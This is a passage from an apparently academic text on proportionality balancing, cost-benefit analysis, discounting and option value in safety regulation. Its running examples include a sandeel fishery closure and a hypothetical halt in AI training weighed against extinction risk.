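Alexy agrees that the formula does not justify the grades that go into it. He compares it with a legal syllogism, in which a judge reasons from "murderers go to prison for life" and "this man is a murderer" to a life sentence. Logic shows what the judge has to prove, but the proof must come from elsewhere. In his view, the numbers only illustrate the real premises, which are judgments about how serious each loss is.

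Petersen (2020), in *Alexy and the "German" Model of Proportionality*, objects that the grades are ordinal, meaning they give an order but no distances. A moderate interference is worse than a light one, but nobody can say it is twice as bad, so the grades cannot be multiplied or divided. Alexy could just as well have chosen 1, 10 and 15 instead of 1, 2 and 4.

This objection does not affect the simplest cases. If intensity is the only factor, the side with the higher grade prevails, whatever rising series of numbers represents the grades. A serious interference outweighs a moderate one whether the two are scored 4 and 2 or 15 and 10.

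The cannabis case is different because it includes a second factor. Suppose the interference is moderate, the danger is serious and the evidence is plausible. Alexy's numbers give 2 ÷ (4 × 1/2) = 1, so the prohibition stands. Petersen's numbers give 10 ÷ (15 × 1/2), or about 1.33, so the prohibition is unconstitutional. The judges' assessment of the facts and the law is the same in both calculations, and only the numbers assigned to it differ.

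Borowski defends Alexy by pointing out that a court needs to know only that one side outweighs the other, not by how much. He also thinks that three rough grades are nearly as easy to justify as a plain ranking. He is right about cases in which only intensity varies. But when a court must weigh the severity of a danger against the weakness of the evidence for it, ranking each is not enough. The court also needs to know how much severity makes up for a given weakness in the evidence, and it cannot work that out from the words "serious" and "plausible". This is a significant gap for safety regulation, where disputed evidence is normal.

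Alexy uses doubling numbers because he thinks they fit the way rights become harder and harder to override as an interference becomes more severe. He refines the three grades into nine, from very trivial to very serious, with values from 1 to 256, and imagines a life sentence for dropping a cigar stub in the street. With doubling numbers, the offender's liberty outweighs the reason for punishing him by 256 to 1. If the grades ran from 1 to 9 and a judge subtracted the lower from the higher, the difference would be only 8.

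This may be a good reason for making the steps grow, but it does not favour doubling over tripling or explain why a judge should multiply intensity by reliability. Alexy's reliability grades are not probabilities, so the product is not an expected loss, although the calculation looks similar. He took the grades from three levels of strictness that the German court uses to review a legislature's factual claims, and a "plausible" claim need not be worth exactly half as much as a reliable one.

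The Portuguese legal theorist David Duarte has tried to repair the formula by separating the two laws of balancing. *Los límites conceptuales de la fórmula positivista del peso de David Duarte* (Silva Sampaio, 2026) sets out Duarte's version. A measure must first bring gains at least as large as its losses. If it does, it must then pass a second test, which requires the certainty of the facts to be at least as great as the losses. Duarte drops abstract weight because it appears in neither law.

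The change can alter a verdict, for example when a measure certainly brings a moderate gain but its serious burden is only plausible. In Alexy's formula, the doubt halves the burden's weight, and the result is a tie: (4 × 1/2) ÷ 2 = 1. Under Duarte's rule, the measure fails immediately because a moderate gain is smaller than a serious loss. He objects to Alexy's formula partly because it lets severity and certainty compensate for each other.

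Silva Sampaio, who worked with Duarte, accepts much of his approach but thinks its precise numerical scale is a fatal problem. Duarte scores gains, losses and certainty from 1 to 256, which brings the incommensurability objection back in full. Silva Sampaio also doubts that anyone can compare an amount of certainty with an amount of loss. Scalia's example of asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy would fairly describe that comparison, since certainty about the evidence and a loss in somebody's life are not even rival goods.

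### How German judges strike down laws

Alexy offers the formula partly as a description of what the German Constitutional Court already does. Petersen tested this description against the case law and found that it fits well when the court decides disputes between private parties or upholds a law. The *Lüth* case of 1958 was a private dispute, in which a Hamburg official had called for a boycott of a film by a director prominent under the Nazis. The laws the court upheld include those on tobacco warnings and cannabis.

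The description fits badly when the judges strike a law down. Petersen read every decision in the court's official reports in which it found a statute unconstitutional at the last step of the proportionality test. More than 85 percent fell into one or more of four patterns:

- **Moving the cost.** The state of Hesse required publishers to give libraries a free copy of every book. The court accepted the aim but ordered compensation for a publisher of expensive art catalogues with small print runs.
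- **Inconsistency.** A statute required officials to publish the names of people who had lost legal capacity through drinking or reckless spending, supposedly to protect those who did business with them. These were only a tenth of all people without legal capacity, so the judges suspected that the real purpose was to shame them.
- **Poor fit.** Hoof caretakers had to qualify fully as farriers. The judges thought that theoretical knowledge would be enough, since a caretaker could refer a difficult horse to a farrier.
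- **Individual hardship.** The court left a law in place but made an exception for a small group that it hit unusually hard, as with the art publisher.

The judges do not have to declare that one great value outweighs another in any of these patterns. In most of the remaining cases, which nearly all concern criminal law or procedure, they do weigh the aim against the right. Even then they correct the law only at the margins, for instance by shortening the list of crimes for which the police may use an intrusive measure. Petersen classified the cases himself, and another reader might sort some of them differently, but 85 percent is high enough that a fair number of disagreements would not change the conclusion.

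These findings help explain how the last step can matter a great deal in Germany, as Grimm found, without making judges general arbiters of value. They also suggest how a court could handle a costly safety measure. German-style judges reviewing the sandeel closure might have kept the fishery shut and required compensation for the Danish crews, without having to decide how much seabirds matter.

The findings give Alexy less support, because if judges reason in other ways when they overrule a legislature, his weight formula describes balancing mainly where the stakes for democracy are lowest.

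### Ranking without a formula

Möller (2012), in *Proportionality*, warns against rejecting balancing because one theory of it is wrong. Nobody gives up on justice because Robert Nozick's theory of it is unconvincing, and critics of proportionality should likewise refute its best version. Borowski's version is a good candidate for the best. He argues that balancing can rationally justify a single outcome in some cases but not all, and that the method is worth having if there are enough such cases. Alexy holds the same view and has never claimed that balancing can do this in every case.

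Borowski's approach needs only three relations, in which one side is weightier than the other, less weighty or equally weighty. The sandeel example with the £1,000 saving suggests that some pairs of options stand in none of these relations. Chang proposes a fourth, which she calls parity. Two options are on a par if they are comparable and differ in value, but the difference favours neither. Mozart and Picasso may be on a par as creative artists. Neither is more creative than the other, but they are not exactly equal either, because one more good sonata would not have put Mozart ahead.

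Parity explains why hard cases do not feel like ties. If two options were truly tied, a judge could toss a coin without regret, but most people would be appalled by a judge who decided a hard case that way. According to Chang, when options are on a par, a person can create a reason for choosing one by committing to it. A judge might instead follow whichever option fits better with existing law.

However, anyone who answers the charge of indeterminacy with parity concedes much of it. The critics claimed that something other than the law decides hard cases, and a judge who creates a reason by committing to an outcome comes close to admitting this. Parity also leaves open who should make the commitment, and a parliament can commit a country to protecting seabirds at least as well as a court can.

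Silva Sampaio proposes replacing both weight formulas with a "reasons model", which uses the concepts of ordinary practical reasoning. Judges would set out the reasons for and against a measure without converting them into amounts, which avoids the trouble with numbers. But they would still have to decide which reasons are stronger, and replacing grades with reasons does not by itself make that decision easier.

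### An experiment with legal experts

How far lawyers' preferences affect their verdicts is an empirical question. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016), in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, tested this on 331 Israeli legal experts in the summer of 2013. Half were graduates studying for a master's degree in law, and the others worked in the public and private sectors. Each read one of sixteen versions of a military plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza and judged whether it was proportionate.

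The researchers varied the plan's goal and its threat to human rights, each in four steps, and assigned the versions at random. The table shows how each step changed the estimated chance that an expert would call the plan proportionate.

| Change in the plan | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It prevents an attack instead of punishing one | +20.0 |
| The attack it prevents would be severe | −1.2 (not significant) |
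| The targets are senior operatives | +7.6 (not significant) |
| Capturing the targets is not feasible | +13.6 (marginally significant) |
| The targets' car is outside the city | +23.7 |
| The targets are on a motorcycle, not in a car | +1.9 (not significant) |

The experts also placed themselves on a scale from extreme right to extreme left, which in Israel largely tracks a hawkish or dovish view of the conflict with the Palestinians. The estimated chance of approval was 90.9 percent for hawks, 78.1 percent for centrists and 52.1 percent for doves. The gap of almost 39 percentage points between hawks and doves was larger than the effect of any single change in the facts. However, there was no sign that the two groups reacted differently to the facts, which shifted approval by similar amounts in both.

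Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues conclude that incommensurability may be less of a problem in practice than critics fear, because experts with different politics responded to the facts in much the same way. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. Moving the car out of the city reduces the danger to bystanders and leaves the goal unchanged, so anyone can see that it improves the plan without knowing how to weigh bystanders against preventing an attack. Hawks and doves disagreed widely on the harder question of how much danger to bystanders a given goal can justify.

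The result for severity is more troubling, because the experts did not approve the plan more often when it would prevent a worse attack. If people weigh a measure's benefit against its burden, a larger benefit should make a difference. The wording of the scenario or the size of the sample may explain this. The researchers found the result surprising and tentatively suggested that lawyers may be more sensitive to the burden on rights than to the worth of the goal.

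The full proportionality test did not reduce the influence of politics either. Far fewer experts approved a plan when it had to pass all the steps rather than only the last one, but the gap between hawks and doves was no smaller and may have been slightly larger. This counts against the hope that a structured test will limit how much a judge's preferences affect the decision.

There are reasons for caution. The researchers could assign facts at random but not political views, so other differences between hawks and doves might explain part of the gap. Counter-terrorism in Israel also divides people far more than fish quotas or pesticide residues do. The experts were judging an imaginary plan, without hearing lawyers argue or having to write a judgment for others to read. *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis* (van Aaken and Sarel, 2022) has since used a similar method to study whether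 the framing of a case affects proportionality judgments. Framing is a separate threat to consistency, since a judge with no political stake in a case might still react to its wording.

### What remains of the charge

Balancing can do more than express the judge's preference, because some comparisons have clear answers. A court can say that a house is worth more than a few bruises, and that a warning label is a small burden compared with the benefit of informing smokers of a serious danger. It can also say that a plan is better if it endangers fewer people for the same gain. A deferential court, which overturns only gross imbalances, will mostly rely on clear comparisons like these, so it avoids much of the objection that balancing is indeterminate.

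Outside the clear cases, critics of balancing are largely right that the law does not settle the answer. But abolishing balancing would not settle it either. Petersen points out that somebody has to choose between values in disputes such as the one over abortion, and that even opponents of balancing accept this. They want the legislature to choose, so their objection is about who should decide. It is strongest when a court overrules an elected parliament and weakest when the court upholds parliament's decision.

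The charge of indeterminacy is hardest to answer when the evidence is uncertain. Alexy's epistemic law requires better evidence for heavier burdens, but no one has found a principled way to say how much better. Two judges might agree that a ban would ruin an industry, that the disease it is meant to prevent is serious, and that the evidence is plausible but incomplete. They could still reach opposite verdicts, and neither could point to a mistake in the other's reasoning.

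## Cost-benefit analysis and the pricing of harm

Cost-benefit analysis appeals to people who distrust judicial weighing mainly because two analysts who disagree about a ban can usually find the number on which they differ. One may expect the ban to prevent forty deaths a year and the other only ten, or they may agree on the deaths and disagree about what preventing them is worth. Being able to find that number is an advantage only if the numbers have a better basis than a judge's sense of proportion.

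### From a list of effects to a verdict

An analyst works in five steps:

1. List the effects of each option, including the option of doing nothing.
2. Estimate how large each effect would be and how likely it is.
3. Value the effects in money, usually by what people would pay to obtain or avoid them.
4. Discount the effects that lie in the future.
5. Compare total benefits with total costs.

Any effect the analyst leaves out of a cost-benefit analysis counts as zero. In an example from The New Republic, a fuel-efficiency rule may lead manufacturers to build lighter, less safe cars, so an analyst who counts only the fuel saved will overrate the rule.

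The law professor Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, describes in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* (2005) how US agencies deal with uncertain science in the second step. They give a best estimate along with a low and a high one. For example, their best estimate might be that a rule would save 25 lives a year, with a range from none to 80. Costs are usually easier to estimate, although early figures are often too high because companies find cheaper ways to comply.

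For the third step, agencies keep lists of prices. In the early 2000s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used $260,000 for a case of chronic bronchitis, $9,000 for an emergency hospital visit for asthma, $83 for a lost working day and $6.1 million for a death. At $6.1 million per death, preventing the five deaths a year that the strictest arsenic limit might prevent is worth about $30 million. The limit would cost $900 million, so it fails the test unless preventing illnesses and other harms is worth another $870 million.

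When several options have benefits that exceed their costs, the usual rule is to choose the one with the largest net benefit. Sunstein distinguishes three views of how far this result should bind a regulator. It may be decisive, create a presumption that officials can rebut (for example, because poor people would gain a great deal), or be one consideration among others.

Official practice is closer to the looser views. In its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025), HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, promised to make clear that a project whose costs exceed its benefits is not automatically poor value for money. US transport officials may adopt a rule whose benefits do not outweigh its costs if they explain why it is still warranted, according to The National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026).

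### The value of a statistical life

Suppose a pollutant exposes each of 100,000 people to a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying this year. On average one of them will die, and nobody knows who. If each would pay 40 euros to remove the risk, the group would pay 4 million euros to avoid one expected death. The value of a statistical life is then 4 million euros. Dividing one person's payment by the risk it removes gives the same answer.

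The figure of 4 million euros is a price for small risks. Nobody in the group has agreed to die for that amount, and hardly anyone would. Whether the price still makes sense when everybody would die at once is a separate question.

Most of the evidence on the value of a statistical life comes from wages. If workers earn an extra $600 a year for accepting an additional 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, the implied value is $6 million. EPA's figure of $6.1 million came mainly from studies of this kind. Where no market exists, economists ask people what they would pay. In one survey, the average American family was willing to pay $70 to protect the spotted owl.

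Governments differ widely in the value they place on preventing a death. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024, while UK transport officials have recently used roughly £2 million for road deaths. The EU has no single binding figure, but analysts often start from a 2012 review in which the OECD suggested $3.6 million in 2005 prices. The €4 million in the running example is therefore fairly typical for Europe and about a third of the US figure.

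### Discounting

Analysts discount a future sum by dividing it by (1 + *r*)ᵗ, where *r* is the discount rate and *t* the number of years. At 7 percent, $1,000 in twenty years is worth about $260 today. US agencies long applied the same rate to health, so preventing 1,000 fatal cancers in twenty years counted the same as preventing about 260 now.

The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling, who wrote *Priceless*, consider it immoral to discount future lives because nobody can put a life in the bank to earn interest. Sunstein, who reviewed the book, agrees that lives earn no interest, and he thinks regulators have applied the discount rate for money to lives without enough reflection. But he also points out that almost everyone would rather remove a risk they face today than an identical one they will face in twenty years.

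His point holds for risks to people already alive, who can compare their own present and future. It does not show that a death in 2060 matters less because the victim has not yet been born. A separate argument for discounting is that money could be invested now instead of spent on safety, and the returns could buy more safety later, but that depends on somebody investing it for that purpose.

In the United States, the official discount rate has changed with the presidency. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets federal agencies' method for cost-benefit analysis in Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, OMB told agencies to calculate results at both 3 percent, based on how consumers trade off present and future spending, and 7 percent, based on the return on private investment.

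A November 2023 revision of Circular A-4 replaced both discount rates with a default of 2 percent. The draft had proposed 1.7 percent, as Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The revision also recommended weighting a dollar more heavily when it goes to a poorer person.

The 2003 circular is now back in force. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), which told OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the older one. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the administration reversed the revisions. The administration kept the 1993 order that requires agencies to assess costs and benefits, and extended it to independent agencies. EPA has since told its staff to use rates that follow the 2003 circular, according to EDGI's *Changes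 to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

In March 2026, OMB issued new discount rates under a different circular, A-94 (OMB, 2026). These rates are for purposes such as comparing leases with purchases, and the covering memorandum states that they do not apply to regulatory analysis.

The UK rate is 3.5 percent above inflation for short-term proposals, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, which accompanies the February 2026 edition of the government's manual on appraisal. Its formula appears in HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026):

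*r* = δ + μ*g* + *L*

Here δ is pure impatience, set at 0.5 percent. The next term allows for people being richer in future and so gaining less from an extra pound. It multiplies *g*, the expected growth in consumption per person (2 percent), by μ, the rate at which the value of an extra pound falls as consumption rises, which the Treasury sets at 1. The last term, *L*, adds 1 percent for catastrophes and other upheavals that could wipe out a project's benefits.

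That last term is awkward for a measure meant to prevent a catastrophe, because a higher chance of catastrophe would raise the discount rate and so shrink the measure's estimated benefit.

The European Commission's guidance for impact assessments recommends 3 percent.

### What the halt would have to achieve

In the running example, the extinction of the EU's 450 million people, at 4 million euros each, is a loss of 1,800 trillion euros. That is about a hundred times the EU's yearly economic output. The expected benefit of the twelve-month halt is this loss multiplied by the reduction in the probability of extinction. The halt costs 100 billion euros, so it breaks even if

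100 billion ÷ 1,800 trillion = 1/18,000.

To pass the cost-benefit test, the halt must reduce the probability of extinction by at least this figure. If the probability without a halt is 1 in 100, the halt needs to remove only about 1/180 of it. If the probability is 1 in 20,000, the halt fails the test even if it removes the danger completely.

The calculation assumes that the catastrophe would happen soon. If it lies 30 years ahead, discounting reduces the loss and raises the break-even probability.

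| Discount rate | Present value of the loss (trillion euros) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 1,800 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 2% (US circular of 2023) | 994 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 3% (US circular of 2003, and EU) | 742 | 1 in 7,400 |
| 7% (US circular of 2003) | 236 | 1 in 2,400 |

Raising the discount rate from 2 to 7 percent, as an American agency might do after an election, makes the halt about four times harder to justify. Using the American value of a statistical life would make the halt about three times easier to justify.

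These differences are small compared with the disagreement about the danger. Suppose one expert thinks a year of safety research would cut the probability of extinction by 1 in 1,000, and another thinks 1 in 1,000,000. Without discounting, the halt is worth 1.8 trillion euros to the first expert and 1.8 billion to the second. At every rate in the table, the first would approve the halt and the second would reject it. The result therefore depends on a probability that nobody has measured and that cannot be derived from wages or interest rates. Sunstein himself accepts that the method has this limit.

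### Break-even analysis

Analysts who cannot estimate a benefit often calculate how large it would have to be to cover the cost, as in the halt example. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (2010) found that US agencies used the value of a statistical life for such calculations.

When the US Department of Justice issued a 2010 rule on access for disabled people, it could not put a price on the independence and dignity that wheelchair users gain from accessible toilets. It instead calculated that, for one of the requirements, the benefits would cover the costs if each use were worth only about five cents.

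*The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) defends breakeven analysis, which requires officials to state what they must believe for the benefits to justify the costs, rather than simply declare that they do. Officials often know enough to reach a conclusion, because they have a lower or an upper bound on the benefit or can compare it with something that already has a price. If they don't, the analysis at least identifies the information they would need.

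The law professor Daniel Farber replied in *Breaking Bad?* the same year. His central objection is that a threshold helps officials only if they already have some idea of the benefit's real size. Otherwise, they know how large the benefit must be but can't judge whether it is that large.

Both are right, but about different cases. Most people can judge whether being able to use a toilet is worth five cents. But hardly anyone has a feel for the difference between 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 180,000, and there is no earlier halt to learn from, so Farber's objection applies almost in full to the running example.

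The threshold still rules out some bad arguments. The halt cannot be dismissed merely because extinction is unlikely, since reducing the risk by 1 in 10,000 would be enough to justify it if the danger were near. Nor does this method support the claim that any chance of preventing extinction justifies any cost, because at these prices a reduction of one in a billion is worth 1.8 million euros.

A regulator choosing among several options needs to know more than the break-even threshold for each. If a six-month halt costs half as much as a year-long one, it breaks even at 1 in 36,000. That threshold is easier to meet, but the shorter halt may still be the worse choice, because researchers might need the whole year to achieve anything. The regulator also has to know how much more safety the second six months would bring.

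### The case against pricing

Ackerman and Heinzerling doubt that wages reveal how much people value their safety, even when the risks are not catastrophic, because workers often know little about a job's dangers or have no better job available. Some studies imply that a unionized worker's life is worth more than double that of a non-unionized one, and others find that Black workers receive less than white workers for accepting risk. Agencies avoid the worst consequences by using one average for everybody, but that average still includes wages that people accepted because they had little bargaining power.

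They also object that a wage study covers only risks to the worker. Somebody who would pay $60 to remove a small risk to herself might pay far more to remove it from her child. People also care about more than the number of deaths. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, while US road crashes killed 43,500 a year, yet few Americans thought the attacks mattered less. Most people mind a risk more if somebody imposes it on them or they cannot control it.

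They object most strongly to the idea that a company may endanger people once it has spent the official sum per life on safety. They see a ban on whaling as an ethical judgment, and consider it absurd to repeal the ban because a survey found that families would pay too little to protect whales.

The law professor Douglas Kysar takes this further in *Regulating from Nowhere* (2010). He argues that a government acts for a community with its own history and with obligations to others, such as foreigners and future generations. A cost-benefit analyst instead adds up gains and losses from no particular standpoint, as if only the total mattered. If a government lets a factory poison a river, it shares responsibility for the poisoning, even if the total is favourable. Kysar values precaution partly because it makes the community consider its own conduct.

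Sunstein's main reply is that every decision about safety implies a price. No one wants to remove all carbon monoxide from city air, because that would mean banning petrol engines. At some point every regulator decides that the next reduction costs too much. If officials reject a rule that would cost 100 million euros and save ten lives, they have in effect refused to pay 10 million euros per life.

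This is true as arithmetic, but it proves less than Sunstein needs, because the officials may have rejected the rule because its cost fell on people who could not bear it, without having any view about the price of a life. The arithmetic can expose inconsistency between rules. According to some studies, US rules have cost anywhere from $100,000 to tens of millions of dollars per life saved. Ackerman and Heinzerling dispute these studies, partly because the studies discount future lives and ignore benefits other than lives saved. If even part of the spread is real, spending the same money differently could save more people.

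He also replies that putting an explicit price on harm can help make the case for safety measures. Cost-benefit studies strongly supported removing lead from petrol. In 2002 OMB used cost-benefit analysis to press for trans fat labels, which the government adopted the following year.

Sunstein concedes, however, that willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so he thinks regulators should protect poor people even when they could pay little for the protection. He also concedes that people sometimes judge differently as citizens than as consumers. For example, someone who has never spent money on whales may, after reflection, vote to protect them.

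In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, EPA announced that it would no longer put a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Its reason, as Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains, was that the old figures implied more certainty than the evidence warranted. EPA would still estimate the tonnes of pollution avoided while it considered other techniques.

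McCabe (2026), who helped write air rules at EPA under President Obama, objects in *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* that officials now have no clear way to compare industry's costs with the public's health. Mondaq considers the outcry excessive, because the Clean Air Act directs the agency to regulate without weighing industry's costs against the monetary value of health benefits, and the legal standards have not changed.

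Governments sometimes act to protect a benefit they have not priced, even when they have priced the cost. UK ministers closed the sandeel fishery with a monetary figure for the lost catch and none for the seabirds, but they wanted to protect the birds. Under an administration that wants less regulation, stating costs in dollars and benefits only as a quantity of pollution makes it easier to treat the benefits as small. Ackerman and Heinzerling wanted officials to stop pricing health benefits so that they would take health more seriously, but EPA's decision shows that dropping the prices does not guarantee that they will.

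### The social cost of carbon

The objection that a judge can reach either result is also made against analysts. In *Cass Sunstein's Cost-Benefit Lite*, Sinden supports it with Sunstein's own study of the arsenic rule. By his calculations, reasonable people could put the rule's yearly benefits as low as $13 million, far below the costs, or as high as $3.4 billion, far above them.

Sinden admits that nearly all legal standards are somewhat indeterminate. She thinks cost-benefit analysis is worse because it looks objective. The public sees a precise figure that few people can check, and the side that can afford the best-credentialed economist has an advantage.

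The social cost of carbon is a harder test than arsenic, because several US administrations have estimated it under the same legal system and with much the same science. It is the money value of the damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Analysts model how much the tonne will warm the planet and what harm the warming will do over centuries, then discount that harm to its present value. The table gives the estimates for a tonne emitted in 2020.

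| Administration | Dollars per tonne | Main choices |
|---|---|---|
| Obama (2016) | 42 | Worldwide damage, 3% |
| Trump, first term | About 1 to 7 | Damage within the US only, 7% and 3% |
| Biden, interim (2021) | 51 | Obama's method, adjusted for inflation |
| Biden, EPA (2023) | 190 | Worldwide damage, newer models, 2% |
| Trump, second term (2025) | None, unless the law plainly requires one | Officials considered the estimates too uncertain |

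The estimate fell by more than four-fifths between 2016 and 2017, largely because the new officials decided to ignore damage abroad and to add a higher discount rate. Climate science changed little in that time, and the slight difference in price years explains very little of the spread. Discounting alone has a large effect. The Obama administration's own estimates ranged from $12 at a 5 percent discount rate to $62 at 2.5 percent.

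So Sinden's charge is largely correct. An agency could use one of these figures to justify a strict limit on power stations and another to justify almost no limit. The method did not determine the answer, and each administration's figure suited its climate policy.

Because the numbers are published, a reader who thinks that damage in Bangladesh should count can see that the first Trump administration left it out, and can add it back. Judges can also spot such omissions. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected fuel-economy standards because the government had given carbon reductions no value, although every estimate in the record was above zero. In 2020 a federal court in California faulted officials for counting only domestic damage when they repealed limits on methane leaks.

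When two judges weigh the same danger differently, nobody can tell how far apart they are. A range of estimates shows the size of the disagreement, which makes it better than an unexplained judgement, provided that officials publish the whole range and explain why they chose a figure within it. If they publish only the figure they prefer, Sinden's criticism applies in full, and a judge's candid written reasons would be more honest.

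Sinden would sometimes use neither method. Legislatures can instead require the strictest limit that industry can feasibly meet, or set an absolute standard. She thinks an absolute standard may work best for irreversible ecological damage because it strengthens the public against well-funded companies. The EU's rule on bees and pesticides was close to such a standard. But legislators who write one have already decided how much cost is acceptable, and they need a method for that decision too.

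An honest analysis of the halt in AI training would report the break-even probabilities next to the experts' estimates, some of which are higher and some lower. Officials would still have to choose, but rejecting the halt because of its cost would commit them to the view that a year of research lowers the risk of extinction by less than about 1 in 18,000, or 1 in 2,400 if they expect the danger in thirty years and discount at 7 percent. Critics could ask them for evidence for that view.

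## What irreversibility changes

Officials who lack evidence about a danger can sometimes wait until they have more. Whether they act first or learn first matters little if they can undo what happens in the meantime, but a great deal if they can't. When a harm can't be undone, an analyst who compares only "allow" with "ban" overlooks the option of deciding later.

### Two meanings of irreversible harm

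Everything is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of somebody who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. People who worry about irreversible harm usually mean something more specific.

"Irreversible harm" can mean an effect that is impossible or very costly to undo. This is a matter of degree, since people can replant a felled forest with enough money and time. The term can also mean the loss of something that no payment replaces. Most people would pay only a limited amount to save a species of tiger, but that amount of money would not make up for its extinction. Sunstein stresses that such goods are not infinitely valuable. People often trade them off against money without regarding the money as a substitute.

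Irreversible harms are often also impossible to compensate with money, but a harm can have either property without the other. A factory owner who buys a custom-made filter cannot get her money back, yet a payment of the same amount would fully compensate her. If customs officers confiscate a family heirloom, no payment can replace it, but they can return it next week. The extinction of a species is irreversible and cannot be compensated with money.

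An irreversible effect leaves later decision-makers with fewer options, and an analyst can include that in a calculation. Compensation can do less when the thing lost is irreplaceable. A payment like the one German judges ordered for the art publisher could help a Danish fisher who loses income, but it could not make up for a seabird colony that disappears.

### Option value

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why a regulator should give up some expected benefit to avoid an irreversible decision. They imagined an authority that must either preserve a redwood forest for recreation or open it to loggers, without yet knowing how much each use is worth. If it preserves the forest, it can still allow logging later, but it cannot bring the forest back after logging. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an analyst should adjust the expected benefits of an irreversible decision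 to account for the options it eliminates.

The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. He showed that an analyst who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often. Using averages leaves out the possibility that new information may arrive, and that someone who has kept both options open can respond to it. Even a regulator who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the expected result should therefore be willing to pay up to the option value to keep the choice open.

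Fisher later named three conditions for option value, which Sunstein quotes. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, the uncertainty must be likely to shrink with time, and at least one alternative must be irreversible.

A hypothetical technology meets all three. It yields 10 a year for two years if it is safe and causes a permanent loss of 200 if it is unsafe. It has a 5 percent chance of being unsafe. A regulator can allow it now, or spend the first year testing it and then decide. For simplicity, the test costs nothing apart from the delay and never finds a safe technology unsafe, and future gains and losses are not discounted.

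| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 200 | 9 |
| Wait a year for a test that finds every fault | 0.95 × 10 | 9.5 |
| Wait a year for a test that finds half of the faults | 0.95 × 10 − 0.025 × 200 | 4.5 |
| Wait a year without a test, then deploy | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 | −0.5 |
| Never deploy | | 0 |

Deploying now passes a simple cost-benefit analysis because its net benefit of 9 is above zero. But waiting is slightly better than deploying now if the test for faults is perfect, and much worse if the test misses half the faults. Waiting without a test is worst, since the regulator loses a year of benefits and learns nothing.

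The general condition is short. If *p* is the chance that the technology is unsafe, *q* the share of faults the test finds, *L* the loss and *b* the yearly benefit, waiting beats deploying when

*p* × *q* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *b*.

The left side is the expected loss that the test prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit lost by waiting a year. In the example, the condition is 10 × *q* > 9.5, so waiting is worthwhile only if the test finds more than 95 percent of the faults.

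False alarms matter almost as much as missed faults. If the test finds every fault but rejects one safe technology in ten, waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.55, so deploying now is better. A test that rejects nearly everything is safe, but the regulator learns little from it.

The test's speed matters even more. A perfect, instant test would raise the project's value from 9 to 19, so the regulator should be willing to pay up to 10 for it. If the test takes a year, it is worth only 0.5. Faster tests are therefore strongly in the interest of both people who want to deploy a technology and people who want its dangers investigated first.

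The example also shows how comparing only "allow" and "ban" can mislead. Deploying now beats a ban if the chance of a fault is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. Waiting for a perfect test beats deploying now if that chance is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. If the chance lies between these two figures, an analyst who ignores the option to wait would approve the technology too early.

Irreversibility affects this result separately from the size of the loss. Suppose the harm is 100 a year, becomes apparent during the first year and stops when the regulator withdraws the technology. The total is still 200 if nobody intervenes, but deploying now is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100, or 14, which is much more than waiting is worth. In that case, the regulator can find out whether the technology is harmful by allowing its use. When the first failure does all the damage, the regulator has to learn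 in some other way, and the value of delay depends on whether it can. Likewise, the value of halting AI training depends partly on what researchers would learn during the halt.

### The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle

Sunstein turns option value into a rule for regulators, which he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When officials face an irreversible loss and do not know how likely or how large it is, or when it will come, they should pay a premium to keep their future choices open. The payment can be money, but it can also be a precaution such as a delay. (He has a separate Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle for losses of extreme size.)

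A government facing a potentially irreversible harm can "act, then learn" or "wait and learn". On climate change, waiting is less cautious than it sounds, because emissions continue while scientists do more research. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, so a government that waits may lose the chance to keep warming low. The American judge Richard Posner therefore described modest early cuts in emissions as buying an option to stop or slow warming later at a lower cost.

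The Rio Declaration uses the word "irreversible" without giving a reason, and the principle of option value provides one. The principle also shows why irreversibility should not trigger precaution automatically. Keeping the option open has no value if there is nothing to learn, or if officials would make the same choice whatever they learned.

It is harder to say how large the premium should be, and Sunstein admits that there is no algorithm for setting it. He also complicates the principle by noting that future generations will probably be richer and know more, so they may handle some problems better than people can today. The cost of keeping an option open may also fall on people who can least afford it. A poor country that gives up cheap coal, for instance, pays for flexibility that richer countries also enjoy.

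Flexibility is sometimes a disadvantage. Sunstein mentions Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would choose badly when he heard the Sirens. If a government keeps the option to log a forest, logging companies will lobby it every year, and giving in once is enough to lose the forest. Officials who expect to have trouble resisting this pressure may do better to protect the forest permanently, although they could not then act on anything they learn later.

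### When restrictions are irreversible too

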